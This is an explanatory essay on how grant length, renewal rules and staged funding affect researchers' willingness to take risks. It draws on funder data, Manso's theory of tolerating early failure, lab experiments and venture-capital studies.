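# Grant Length, Funding Cycles and Risk-Taking in Research

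## What grant length means and how long grants run

A research grant is money that a government agency, charity or other funder promises a researcher for a fixed time, usually through a university. A grant can last a few months or seven years, and when it runs out the researcher has to find more money or stop. Much of the argument about how long grants should last is about whether short funding cycles push researchers toward safe work that is easy to show, or make bad work easier to stop.

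Funders that offer long grants tend to justify them by saying that they let researchers take more risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, lengthened its awards from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets researchers "take more risk" (quoted in Myers and Tham, 2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*). The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, describes its grants as longer-term money for "ambitious and high-risk research" (*Work Programme 2027*, ERC, 2026). When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion for foundational research in August 2026, it encouraged scientists with long-term questions to ask for up to five years of funding, so that they need not produce "incremental results to secure the next award". But it also urged them to make more use of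 its rapid, short grants to test new ideas quickly. NSF plans experiments on whether award duration affects the quality and ambition of results.

### Four meanings of "a longer grant"

People who ask for longer grants may want more years of promised money, more years between reviews, more money in total, or a longer secure income for the researcher and the people in the lab. Grant duration is only the first of these, the time for which the funder promises the money. A longer duration often brings the other three, but not always. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, an article on a Springer Nature site, describes an eight-year award from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke whose last three years depend on a favourable review after year five. This could be called an eight-year grant or a five-year grant with a good chance of three more. The difference matters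 a good deal to a researcher deciding whether to start a project that might show nothing for six years.

Two awards can both last five years and have little else in common. An ERC Starting Grant, for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, runs for up to five years. A researcher can receive only one, so the holder must eventually enter an open competition for a different grant with a new proposal. On the ERC's current timetable, grants are signed more than fourteen months after the application deadline, so a holder who wants no gap in funding has to apply before the end of the fourth year. The ERC pays up to €1.5 million, plus up to €1 million (€2 million for researchers who move to Europe) for further costs that the applicant can justify. The researcher normally remains an employee of the host institution, and the employment contract determines what happens to the salary after the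 grant ends.

HHMI's Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, also early in their careers, get five years too. HHMI then evaluates their progress, and those who pass get a second five-year term without competing again. HHMI employs the scholars, so a good evaluation extends their salary and benefits as well as their research money. A study that recorded only duration would treat these two awards as the same.

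### Projects, people and renewal

Grants differ in purpose as well as length. A project grant pays for a specified piece of research. The standard American example is the R01, the most common grant for independent research projects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The R01 supports a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project", according to NIH's *Research Project (R01)* page. A person-based award goes to a researcher, who may change projects without asking the funder again. HHMI gives awards of this kind to its Investigators, established scientists who stay in their university labs, draw their full salary from the institute and choose their own problems. ERC grants are closer to project grants than the ERC's reputation for freedom might suggest, because applicants propose a particular project and panels judge the proposal,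 though grantees may take the money to another institution.

Renewal is a decision, usually competitive, to fund the same researcher or project for a further period. An R01 holder renews by competing for another project period. HHMI reviews its Investigators every seven years and can renew them indefinitely. A funding cycle consists of applying, receiving money, undergoing review and applying again, so it is longer than the grant itself. Selection for a five-year ERC grant takes fourteen months, which makes the cycle more than six years long. Some cycles also follow a fixed calendar. UC Davis Health lists the HHMI Investigator competition as opening once every five years, next in September 2027.

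Grant length might affect the research itself by influencing whether scientists try an untested approach or use one that already works, a choice economists call exploration versus exploitation. Suppose a lab has a reliable test for some property of proteins. It can run the test on twenty more proteins, which will almost certainly yield a paper, or spend two years trying to build a better test, which may yield nothing. If the lab has a three-year grant and faces a selection process as slow as the ERC's, it must apply again after about twenty-two months. By then it will have results for the twenty proteins, but it might not have finished a new test, and a reviewer who sees a half-built method cannot easily tell slow progress from failure. If the new test is hopeless, though, the same deadline gives the funder a chance to stop paying for it. Short grants could therefore discourage worthwhile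 exploration or end failing projects sooner, and evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

### How long current grants run

NSF's grants are short by the standards of public funders. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, NSF estimated that its 2025 research grants averaged 3.0 years, with a mean annual award of $192,400 and a median of $154,200. The average length has changed little since 2022, when it was 3.1 years (NSF, 2023). The 2027 request assumes 3.2 years, although it would cut new research grants from 5,800 to 2,100.

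R01s last longer. NIH awards them for one to five years, and 80 per cent of the 5,467 it awarded in 2015 ran for four or five, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the average award for R01s and their equivalents at $664,005, up from $606,438 the year before. For most grants that is one year's money, because NIH has usually paid a year at a time, but in 2025 it paid for several years of some grants up front, which raised the average. *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that NIH paid for several years up front on twice as many competitive project grants as in 2024, at a cost of $2.2 billion. NIH's budget proposal for 2027, which AAMC quotes, would extend up-front payment to all competitive project grants.

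Paying for a grant up front doesn't change its length, but it makes the later years more secure because they no longer depend on future budgets. It also leaves less money for other new grants. New and renewed R01-equivalent awards fell from 7,000 to 5,471 in one year. The success rate fell from 18.7 to 13.0 per cent, partly because applications rose by 12 per cent.

Longer grants also reduce the number of new grants a funder can start each year, even when it pays yearly. A funder that can support 300 researchers at a time starts 100 grants a year if each lasts three years, but only 60 if each lasts five. Something like this may have happened in Australia, where the main medical research funder raised the share of four- and five-year awards among its project grants from 11 per cent in 2012 to 40 per cent in 2015. Its success rate then fell to a record low of 13.7 per cent.

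Grants to individuals who work on AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, are at the short end of the scale. Many of these people are independent researchers, who live on grants rather than working for a university, company or institute, and they often get money for six to twelve months at a time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which supports organisations as well as individuals, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each. A commenter on *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* quoted an application page that ruled out any grant ending after 31 August 2025, which left successful applicants with only months of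 funding.

Current awards therefore differ in length by a factor of about ten, and in size by much more:

| Grant | Length | Sum | How support continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grant | up to 5 years | up to €1.5 million, plus up to €1 million for extra costs | application for a different grant |
| ERC Consolidator Grant | up to 5 years | up to €2 million, plus up to €1 million | application for a different grant |
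| ERC Advanced Grant | up to 5 years | up to €2.5 million, plus up to €1 million | new proposal |
| NSF research grant | 3.0 years on average | $192,400 a year on average | new competitive proposal |
| NIH R01 | 1 to 5 years, mostly 4 or 5 | $664,005 on average in 2025, mostly for one year | competition for a further period |
| HHMI Investigator | 7 years | about $11 million | review, with no limit on renewals |
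| AI safety grant to an individual | often 6 to 12 months | typically $10,000 to $150,000 | new application |

The HHMI award is the longest on the list and by far the largest. The figure for it, from UMass Amherst (2024), works out to nearly $1.6 million a year, about eight times the NSF average.

### Why the effect of length is hard to isolate

The same pattern runs through American university research as a whole. Myers and Tham, who work at Harvard Business School, took their figures from Dimensions, a database that gathers public records from a large number of funders. They began with 311,477 grants that researchers at about 150 of the largest US research universities received between 2000 and 2012. They kept those from American funders with a known sum, and then those of no more than ten years and $2 million, which left 222,041. The median grant at these institutions is about $300,000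 over three years. Grants of more than six years are very rare, and fewer than 1.5 per cent of the total were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. A long, modest grant, the sort that might work as insurance for a patient researcher, barely exists. (The cap on size removed some 37,000 grants together with the cap on length, so the sample is a poor guide to very large awards.)

It is unclear why funders choose such similar grant lengths. Myers and Tham suggest that they may be right to do so, because it can make sense to fund a small part of a risky project and decide about the rest after seeing the results. The cause may instead be administrative, since long commitments strain budgets and some agencies limit them by rule. NIH, for example, caps a single segment of a grant at five years.

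Whatever the cause, the link between length and funding makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. In these data, a grant that is one year longer is worth, on average, about $500,000 more in total and about $40,000 more per year. So if holders of five-year grants do bolder work than holders of three-year grants, they also had about $1 million more in total, or $80,000 more per year. The bolder work could be due to the extra time or to what the extra money bought, such as another postdoc.

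Nor is there a clean way to adjust for this, because the total *A*, the yearly budget *y* and the duration *D* are bound together by simple arithmetic:

*A* = *y* × *D*

If a funder extends a $600,000 grant from three years to six without changing the total, the yearly budget falls from $200,000 to $100,000, and the lab may have to let someone go. If the yearly budget stays the same, the total doubles. Either comparison might suit some purpose, but neither changes length alone. The ERC's rules keep the yearly maximum the same by reducing the maximum grant in proportion when a project is shorter, so a three-year Starting Grant is worth at most €900,000 before any additional funding.

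Results from short and long grants can also differ because different people hold them. This is a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who applies or who wins. A treatment effect is a change that the grant itself causes in what a researcher does. HHMI chooses scientists who have already done exceptional work, and they might well have gone on doing it with three-year grants. Researchers also choose which grants to apply for. In 2015 NIH introduced an award that offered more time but less money, partly to encourage new directions. Someone who needs little equipment and has other sources of income may accept those terms, while the head of a large, expensive lab may not. If the two would have done different kinds of research anyway, their results will differ even if the extra time has no effect on either.

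If long grants change researchers' behaviour, funders should get more ambitious work by lengthening the grants of existing holders. If long grants mainly attract or select ambitious people, lengthening existing grants would do little until the mix of holders changed, and better selection might achieve as much with shorter grants.

The cleanest test would randomly give similar researchers grants of different lengths, with the sums varied separately. Myers and Tham judged this experiment too expensive for them to run, because the median grant was $300,000, and they found almost no natural experiments to use instead. So they asked 4,175 American professors about hypothetical grants of random length and size.

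## The case for long grants that tolerate early failure

The main theoretical argument for long grants comes from the economics of pay. Suppose an employer wants a worker to try something new but can see only whether the work succeeds. A bonus for success this year encourages the worker to repeat whatever worked last year, since that is usually the surest way to earn it. The economist Gustavo Manso (2011) concludes in *Motivating Innovation* that the employer should instead tolerate early failure, sometimes even pay for it, and save the reward for success that comes late. If the employer is a funder and the worker a researcher, a long grant that continues despite bad early results seems fairly close to that contract.

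### Why a funder might pay for failure

Manso's model has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk, which takes no effort and succeeds least often. Let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *e* the new method's chance on a first try, and *s* its chance on a second try after the first has worked. Manso assumes that

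*e* < *p* < *s*

so the new method looks worse to begin with, but one success is enough to make it look better than the old one. To explore, in this model, is to try the new method, stay with it if it works and go back to the known method if it doesn't.

The funder sees results but not methods, and it cannot fine the researcher, so it can only decide in advance how much to pay for each possible record of successes and failures. The cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore pays nothing for success in the first period, because the known method is more likely to succeed early and a reward for early success would mostly encourage using it. The contract also pays nothing for failure in the second period, since that would only encourage idleness. It pays for success in the second period, whether or not the first went well. If the new method is risky enough and the researcher is sufficiently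 tempted by the known one, the contract also pays for failure in the first period, because an early failure is then the best evidence that the researcher tried the new method.

The order of results therefore matters as well as their number. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, and even two failures can earn more than a success followed by a failure. In *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), a summary for general readers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Manso lists academic tenure, golden parachutes (payments to dismissed executives) and debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws among the institutions that protect people in this way.

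Research funders can keep paying a researcher after a failure, which has much the same effect as a bonus for failing, something they don't offer. Manso shows that when a researcher is inclined to play safe, the funder should commit to paying past the point at which it would rather stop. The commitment costs the funder something, but it makes exploration more attractive from the start because a failure need not end the funding.

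This result reverses if the main danger is shirking. The threat of losing the money then discourages it, and the funder should end the grant sooner than the results alone would justify. In Manso's model, shirking is the main danger with researchers who find routine work tedious, because they need little persuading to try something new and the funder only has to keep them working. So the argument for tolerance is strongest for people who have a safe line of work available and would otherwise choose it.

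### Two methods and a renewal rule

A small example separates the length of a grant from the rule for renewing it. A known method succeeds half the time. A new method is good with probability 0.3, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise bad, in which case it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of working first time is therefore

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The researcher may switch methods once, after the first period, and *T* more periods follow. If the new method works the first time, the probability that it is good rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and its expected success rate from then on is about 74 per cent. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method.

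With guaranteed funding, the expected number of successes is:

- exploring: 0.34 + (0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5)*T* = 0.34 + 0.58*T*
- exploiting: 0.5 + 0.5*T*

Exploring lowers the expected number of successes by 0.16 in the first period and raises it by 0.08 in every later one, so it is worthwhile once *T* exceeds 2. This is the familiar case for long grants. A researcher who finds a better method needs time to use it, and with only one or two periods left, the search isn't worthwhile.

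Now suppose that a failure in the first period ends the funding. The explorer reaches the later periods only if the new method worked, and the exploiter only if the known one did:

- exploring: 0.34 + (0.34 × 0.735)*T* = 0.34 + 0.25*T*
- exploiting: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5)*T* = 0.5 + 0.25*T*

The explorer starts 0.16 behind and never catches up, however long the funding would have lasted.

| Later periods (*T*) | Guaranteed: explore | Guaranteed: exploit | Failure ends funding: explore | Failure ends funding: exploit |
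|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 3.82 | 3.50 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The result that exploring is never worthwhile under the harsh rule depends on the numbers chosen. Exploring can be worthwhile under that rule only if two successes in a row are more likely with the new method than with the known one (*e* × *s* greater than *p*²), and here both chances are 0.25. If the new method were good with probability 0.4, exploring would be worthwhile under the harsh rule once *T* exceeded 1. The rule discourages ideas with poorer odds, which are the ones funders mean when they talk about risk.

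The same numbers show why Manso's contract might pay for an early failure. Explorers and exploiters are equally likely to succeed twice in a row, so a prize for two successes would give nobody a reason to explore. But an explorer is about a third more likely than an exploiter to fail the first time (0.66 against 0.5).

Most funders fall somewhere between a guarantee and an automatic stop. Suppose the funder always renews after a success and renews with probability *q* after a failure. Exploring then pays when

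*q* × *T* > 2

Halving the chance of renewal after a failure therefore has the same effect on the researcher's choice as halving the time that follows. With six periods to come, exploring is the researcher's better choice if the funder renews more than one in three grants after a failure, but with only three to come, the funder has to renew more than two in three.

The renewal rule can matter more than the grant's length. If the funder is certain to renew, a series of one-period grants gives a researcher the same reason to explore as one long grant. A seven-period grant with a strict review after the first period gives the researcher no reason to explore. Lengthening a grant but keeping its early review might therefore change very little.

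### Promises and feedback

A researcher funded by a series of short grants has to believe that they will be renewed. Manso compares a long contract with a series of one-period contracts, each of which pays only for that period's result. The short contracts work just as well for getting people to use a known method. They always cost the funder more when the goal is exploration, and they cannot motivate it at all if the new method takes enough extra effort. Rewarding success in the first period leads the researcher to use the known method, while rewarding failure leads them to do nothing. To encourage exploration, the funder has to promise a reward for the first period's work that depends on what happens in the second, and then keep that promise.

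Manso allows that such a promise can rest on reputation instead of a written contract. A foundation that makes one-year grants but has kept funding its grantees through bad years might therefore offer most of the benefits of a long grant. A new funder, or one whose priorities change every year, would find this harder, and its applicants may have reason to trust only a written commitment to several years of funding.

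Researchers whose early failures are tolerated still need feedback. In the model, exploration is worthwhile only because the researcher learns from the first period and can change course. In the example, someone who never found out how the new method was doing, and so stuck with it, would average 0.34 successes a period, compared with 0.5 for the known method, and would fall further behind the longer the grant ran. Manso finds that when the funder is the better judge of results, it must tell the researcher how the work is going without penalizing bad news. A grant with frank expert criticism every year, from people with no power to stop the money, would come closer to this than a seven-year grant with no contact until the final report.

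### A test with a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory by asking people at a Harvard Business School laboratory to run a lemonade stand on a computer. In each of 20 periods, subjects chose the stand's location and the lemonade's lemon content, sugar content, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district, but mentioned never having tried another location. The best strategy was to sell sweet, pink lemonade at a low price at the school. Subjects who moved there had to change at least two other things before they did as well as the previous manager, so a first attempt could easily look like a mistake.

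Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to different payment schemes and paid them in francs, an experimental currency worth one cent per franc. The third scheme in the table is a simple version of Manso's contract because it pays subjects only for profits made after the first ten periods, so poor early results don't reduce their pay. The last two schemes add a threat to end the experiment early.

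| Payment scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Subjects at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a period, whatever happens | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
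| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone stopped | 59% | 65% |

Ordinary pay for performance did worst of the first three schemes. Subjects under it mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe, and the more risk-averse among them explored least. The tolerant scheme also produced the highest average profit, 111 francs a period against 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for pay for performance. The scheme itself might have hinted that there was something to find, so Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing schemes and had them roll a die to decide which one they got. The gap remained, with 69 per cent of those who drew the tolerant scheme ending at the best location against 39 per cent of the others.

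The most telling result for grants is the drop from 80 to 45 per cent when Ederer and Manso added the threat of early termination. Both schemes offered 20 periods and the same share of late profits, and differed only in what happened after a poor start. The two figures are not quite comparable because the lower one excludes subjects who were stopped early, but the threat was still clearly harmful when Ederer and Manso compared all subjects' locations at the halfway point. The benefit of compensating those who were stopped is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant in the halfway comparison.

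The harm also depended on the 800-franc threshold, which Ederer and Manso chose because a subject could reach it without exploring. If safe work had been certain to fall short, the threat might have pushed people towards the school. A grant review that requires a steady run of papers is like the 800-franc rule, but a review that only a real advance could pass would create different incentives.

A laboratory result like this is limited evidence. The subjects earned about $24 for an hour's work, and the designers had made sure there was a better strategy to find, which few scientists can count on. In March 2025, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University set out to repeat the experiment with the first three payment schemes. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* lists the trial as ongoing, with a planned end in April 2026.

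### Whether tolerance invites shirking

Manso's contract tolerates early failure but still pays for success at the end. Funders might reasonably worry that researchers who cannot lose their funding will stop working. Manso's answer is that the late reward gives them a reason to work from the start, because anyone who idles through the first period learns nothing that would help to earn it.

The lemonade experiment supports this fairly well. Subjects on the tolerant scheme spent an average of 31 seconds on each decision, compared with 30 seconds for those on pay for performance and 24 for those on the fixed wage. They took longer than the fixed-wage group even in the first ten periods, when their profits earned them nothing. About 82 per cent of them kept careful notes of their choices and profits, against 55 per cent of the fixed-wage group. Subjects on the fixed wage, which tolerated failure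 but offered no reward for later success, explored a lot but searched less systematically.

In a second, simpler experiment, Ederer and Manso found that tolerating early failure led many subjects to shirk when exploration was unlikely to succeed. Thirty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a two-round game about prospecting for gold. In each round they could dig in a mountain that paid out half the time, dig in an unknown mountain that was either rich in both rounds or empty in both, or stay at home. The tolerant scheme counted only second-round gold towards their pay, while ordinary pay for performance counted both rounds. When the unknown mountain had a 35 per cent chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the tolerant scheme and only one stayed at home, while 9 tried it first under pay for performance. When the chance was 5 per cent, 17 of the 30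 stayed at home in the first round under the tolerant scheme, and nobody did under pay for performance. An employer would have earned slightly more with the tolerant scheme than with pay for performance in the first case (91 units against 87), but much less in the second (59 against 76).

Tolerating early failure is therefore worthwhile when the researcher has a promising idea to explore and stands to gain if it works. In science the late reward is usually a renewal, a better job or a reputation, and most researchers want all three. But a long grant to someone with no promising idea, or with nothing to gain from success when the grant ends, looks more like the fixed wage.

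### Investors who keep paying

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) studied venture-backed companies that later went public. They measured each investor's tolerance by its willingness to keep funding ventures that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure, as Manso's theory would predict. Tian and Wang argue that this is not just because tolerant investors pick better start-ups.

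Venture capitalists commonly pay in rounds, so Tian and Wang's measure is close to the renewal rule in the example above and has little to do with the length of any one commitment. Their sample also includes only companies that did well enough to go public. The tolerant investors presumably kept funding other companies that never recovered, and a comparison of survivors cannot show how much money they lost on those. The nearest equivalent in science is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares HHMI's investigators with NIH grantees. Its results also favour tolerance, although HHMI's awards differ from NIH's in several other ways.

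### What reviewers can see before the results are in

The funder in Manso's model sees only success or failure, whereas a real reviewer can look at a half-built instrument or a well-run experiment that had a negative result. If reviewers can recognise good exploratory work while it is still failing, it seems a funder could use short grants and renew them only for the people who are exploring well.

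Manso considers this possibility and finds that it weakens the case for tolerance without removing it. A funder with imperfect evidence of what the researcher has been doing should reward the work directly as well as the results, and should give the work more weight as the evidence improves. But unless the funder can see the researcher's choices perfectly, the payments for results should still forgive early failure and reward late success.

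The two-method example suggests that imperfect evidence could still help a lot. Suppose reviewers recognise and renew half of the explorers whose first attempt fails, and drop everyone else who fails. Exploring then yields slightly more expected successes than not exploring (0.755 against 0.75) with only one period to follow, whereas under guaranteed funding it needed more than two periods to come out ahead. Both totals are lower than under a guarantee, because the funder drops many people who would have gone on to succeed, but the incentive to explore is stronger. The objection therefore weakens the case for long grants more than the case for tolerating failure. If reviewers are good at telling an honest failure from a wasted year, a funder can encourage bold research with short grants.

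They may not be good at it, and advocates of long grants often cite the case of Mario Capecchi. In 1980 Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH for money to test whether new DNA could find and alter a chosen gene inside a living mammalian cell. The reviewers thought the new DNA was so unlikely to find its match that the work was "not worthy of pursuit". Capecchi went ahead anyway with money meant for other projects. The DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* notes that he could have lost all of his research funding if the work had failed. According to Continuum, the University of Utah's magazine, when he applied again four years later the reviewers approved the grant enthusiastically and told him, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi received a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize for the technique, now known as gene targeting.

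The story shows that expert reviewers can be badly wrong about an important idea, and that a scientist may need several years of protected money to prove it. It is less clear that the story supports long grants in particular. Capecchi did the work on an ordinary NIH grant, and it survived because he was free to move money between projects and willing to take a risk that most people would decline. Reviewers rejected the work when they had only a proposal to judge, and rightly approved it once they had results. No one knows how they would have judged the half-finished work in 1982.

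One success also doesn't show how often such gambles succeed. In the two-method example, seven in ten new methods are bad, and the researchers who try them don't win Nobel Prizes for it. To know whether NIH should have been more tolerant in 1980, one would need to count the other researchers who diverted money to a long shot and lost it, but nobody tells their stories. It is also uncertain how much harm the original refusal could have done. In 1987, the year Capecchi knocked out a gene in mouse embryonic stem cells, Oliver Smithies independently repaired the same gene, according to the International Society for Transgenic Technologies. If Capecchi had taken the reviewers' advice, gene targeting would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

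## The case for short grants renewed in stages

A funder knows more about a project after a year than when it chose it, but it can do little with that knowledge if it has already promised three years of money. Advocates of staged funding want money released in parts, with each part depending on a review of the previous one, so that funders can act on early results.

The argument is strongest where funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe a study they did with William Kerr of one large and successful venture capital firm, whose partners had scored each start-up when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the start-ups' eventual performance was 0.1, close to zero, and nearly 60 per cent of the investments returned less than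 the firm had put in. The scores cover only companies the firm chose to back, so the partners may have been better at spotting the hopeless ones, but they could barely tell in advance which of the companies they backed would do well.

### Milestones in place of a long promise

In *Fund People, not Projects V*, a 2021 essay on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón doubts that much research takes too long to be judged along the way, a common objection to staged renewal. He is suspicious of a hypothetical Dr. X who promises Nobel-worthy results in 20 years and insists that nobody can evaluate the work before then, because almost any work leaves something to look at. Someone building an instrument can show prototypes, and a theorist can show partial results and failed approaches. The Human Genome Project took over a decade but produced results throughout, and the Apollo programme was demonstrating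 rockets within two years. Ricón could not think of a long project that would have been impossible to assess while it was under way.

Both of those projects had a fixed goal and a plan, which makes progress easier to measure than when a researcher is still looking for a good problem. Ricón responds that exploratory work has a structure too. After a year, a mathematician may have only explorations of an unsolved problem to show, but people who have done similar work can tell whether those explorations were sensible. They might even worry if the researcher had failed too few times.

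If that is right, a string of shorter grants can give a long project all the time it needs while letting the funder cut, renew or increase the money along the way. Choosing a grant length then means choosing how far apart to put the milestones. The first might come after one, two or three years, depending on the field. For a problem that needs five years of exploration, Ricón suggests an assessment halfway through. He would hold reviews more often where they are cheap, where progress is easy to judge and where researchers trust the reviewers to be fair. For well-defined projects, he would hold them as often as monthly.

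Ricón's objection that Manso's model leaves out interim reports isn't quite fair, because Manso does consider a funder with imperfect evidence of the work. Like Manso, Ricón doesn't want reviewers to penalize a failed experiment, but he trusts reviewers more than Manso does.

One test case is the physicist Max Planck, who finished his doctorate around 1879 and published the work that began quantum theory in 1900. Donald Braben, who ran a funding scheme called Venture Research, describes this as a 20-year search. Ricón replies that Planck worked on a series of problems, could have explained each of them to a panel, and only gradually came to the one that mattered. This seems a fair account of the research, but panels might not have kept funding him. Ricón also thinks Planck's earlier papers were probably of little consequence, so a modern Planck would have needed several sets of reviewers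 to see promise in minor results.

Ricón makes an exception for projects whose first stage looks unimpressive. Suppose a biologist wants to spend five years building a cheaper methylation array, a tool for reading chemical marks on DNA, and another five using it to collect enough data for a much better way of estimating age from those marks. The new array does nothing that existing ones can't, so a panel that sees only the array may refuse the second grant. Expecting this, the biologist may settle for a lesser project that will look good after five years.

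Ricón's remedy is a "research program grant". The researcher sets out the whole plan at the start, and the funder pays for the array and guarantees funding for the next five years if it works. This is effectively a ten-year promise with one condition, which concedes a good deal to the case for long grants. But the biologist can meet that condition by doing the work well. The biologist would have a reason to avoid the project if renewal depended on whether reviewers found the array impressive, but not if it depended on whether the array worked.

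### What a promise to continue costs the funder

Manso's model is about getting a researcher to explore. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, ask which projects a funder will start if its policy is to tolerate failure. They assume the funder must apply one policy to all its projects, because a reputation for patience, or a slow bureaucracy, affects every project alike.

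In their model an entrepreneur needs *X* for a first stage and *Y* for a second. The first stage works as a test, which the project passes with probability *p*. The second stage has an expected payoff of *S* if the project passed and *F* if it failed. Leaving out interest, they assume that

*F* < *Y* < *S*

so after a failure the second stage costs more than it is likely to return. A flexible investor stops at that point. A committed investor carries on, because stopping would cost it more in reputation than it expects to lose on the project.

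Entrepreneurs dislike being stopped, so they will give a committed investor a larger share of the company, and some will start only if they can find one. In this respect tolerance encourages innovation, as Manso found. But it also changes what the project is worth. If *d* is the harm to the entrepreneur of being stopped, the two policies create a total value of:

- committed: *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *X* − *Y*
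- flexible: *p*(*S* − *Y*) − *X* − (1 − *p*)*d*

(Both totals must also cover the salary the entrepreneur gives up, which is the same in each.) Subtracting one from the other shows that flexibility is better whenever

*Y* − *F* > *d*

that is, when the expected loss from carrying on after a failure is greater than the harm of being stopped.

An example from their 2015 paper shows how large that loss can be. A start-up needs $11 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion, so investing in it loses $1 million on average. If a test can show whether the chance is really 10 per cent or zero, the news will be good one time in ten. A flexible investor spends the $11 million only after good news, when the start-up's expected value is $100 million and the expected gain is $89 million. The test is therefore worth a tenth of $89 million, or $8.9 million.

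If the test costs $1 million, the flexible investor expects to gain $7.9 million. A tolerant investor, who commits to the second stage whatever the test shows, would spend $12 million for an expected return of $10 million. It would expect to lose money even if the entrepreneur gave it the whole company, so it turns the project down.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental when the gap between *S* and *F* is wider, holding constant the chance of passing the test and the overall expected payoff. The more experimental a project is, the more likely it is that only a flexible investor can fund it. An extremely risky project may not be experimental at all. The investor may learn nothing from its first stage, as would be the case with Dr. X's 20-year plan, and the right to stop is then worthless.

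Competition between investors can make radical ideas even harder to fund. If most entrepreneurs dread losing their funding partway through, every investor may choose to be tolerant of early failure to attract them. That leaves no one to fund an entrepreneur with a radical idea who would accept a harsh review. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think this may explain why Europe and Japan produce few radical start-ups, but their evidence is anecdotal. They also apply the idea to doctoral programmes. Chicago has a reputation for dropping many students after their general exams, while MIT graduates most of those it admits, so Chicago should be more willing to admit unconventional applicants. They give no admissions data to check this.

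The finding that companies with tolerant investors are more innovative doesn't contradict the model, because it leaves out the companies those investors turned away. A study by Nanda, Rhodes-Kropf and Michael Ewens provides somewhat better evidence. It compares start-ups first funded in 2002–2005 with those first funded in 2006–2010. In the later period, Amazon's cloud computing made it much cheaper to try out some kinds of internet business, and venture capitalists in those sectors began backing younger founders and fewer people who had started companies before. This fits the model's prediction that investors take more chances on unproven people when initial tests cost less, though the study didn't examine the effect of harsher reviews.

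Grant funders don't need to make a profit, which limits how far this applies to them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge that universities and government laboratories tolerate a lot of failure and have still produced many great innovations. A foundation could accept the loss on projects that fail early. But its budget is limited, and it can't use money promised to a failing project to fund another one.

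### What $3 million buys

Suppose a foundation has $3 million for projects that each cost $100,000 a year for three years, the same size and length as the median grant in Myers and Tham's data. One project in five is good, the rest produce nothing, and nobody can tell from the proposals which are good. If the foundation promises all three years at the start, it can fund ten projects, of which two should be good.

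Now suppose it promises one year and then holds a review. Let *s* be the share of good projects that the review keeps and *f* the share of bad ones. Every project costs $100,000 for the first year, and those that continue cost another $200,000, so the average cost per start, in thousands of dollars, is

100 + 200(0.2*s* + 0.8*f*)

If a review keeps 90 per cent of good projects and 25 per cent of bad ones, 38 per cent of all projects continue. Each project started then costs $176,000 on average, and the foundation can afford to start about 17. If the review is no better than a coin toss, the average cost is $200,000 and the foundation can afford to start 15.

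| How the foundation spends $3 million | Projects started | Projects finished | Good projects finished | Good projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years promised at the start | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Review keeps 90% of good and 25% of bad projects | 17.0 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Review is a coin toss | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

To find how good the review has to be, divide the budget by the cost per start and multiply by 0.2*s*, the chance that a project is good and survives. Staging wins if the answer is more than two:

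3,000 × 0.2*s* / (100 + 40*s* + 160*f*) > 2

600*s* > 200 + 80*s* + 320*f*

*s* > 0.385 + 0.615*f*

This standard is fairly easy to meet. If the review caught every bad project, it could wrongly stop 61 per cent of the good ones and staging would still beat full grants. If it kept 90 per cent of the good projects, it would need to stop only about one bad project in six. Under full grants, $2.4 million of the $3 million goes to bad projects, so even a modest saving there pays for enough new starts to replace the good projects the review loses. But if the review keeps good and bad projects at the same rate, staging can't beat full grants at any rate below 100 per cent.

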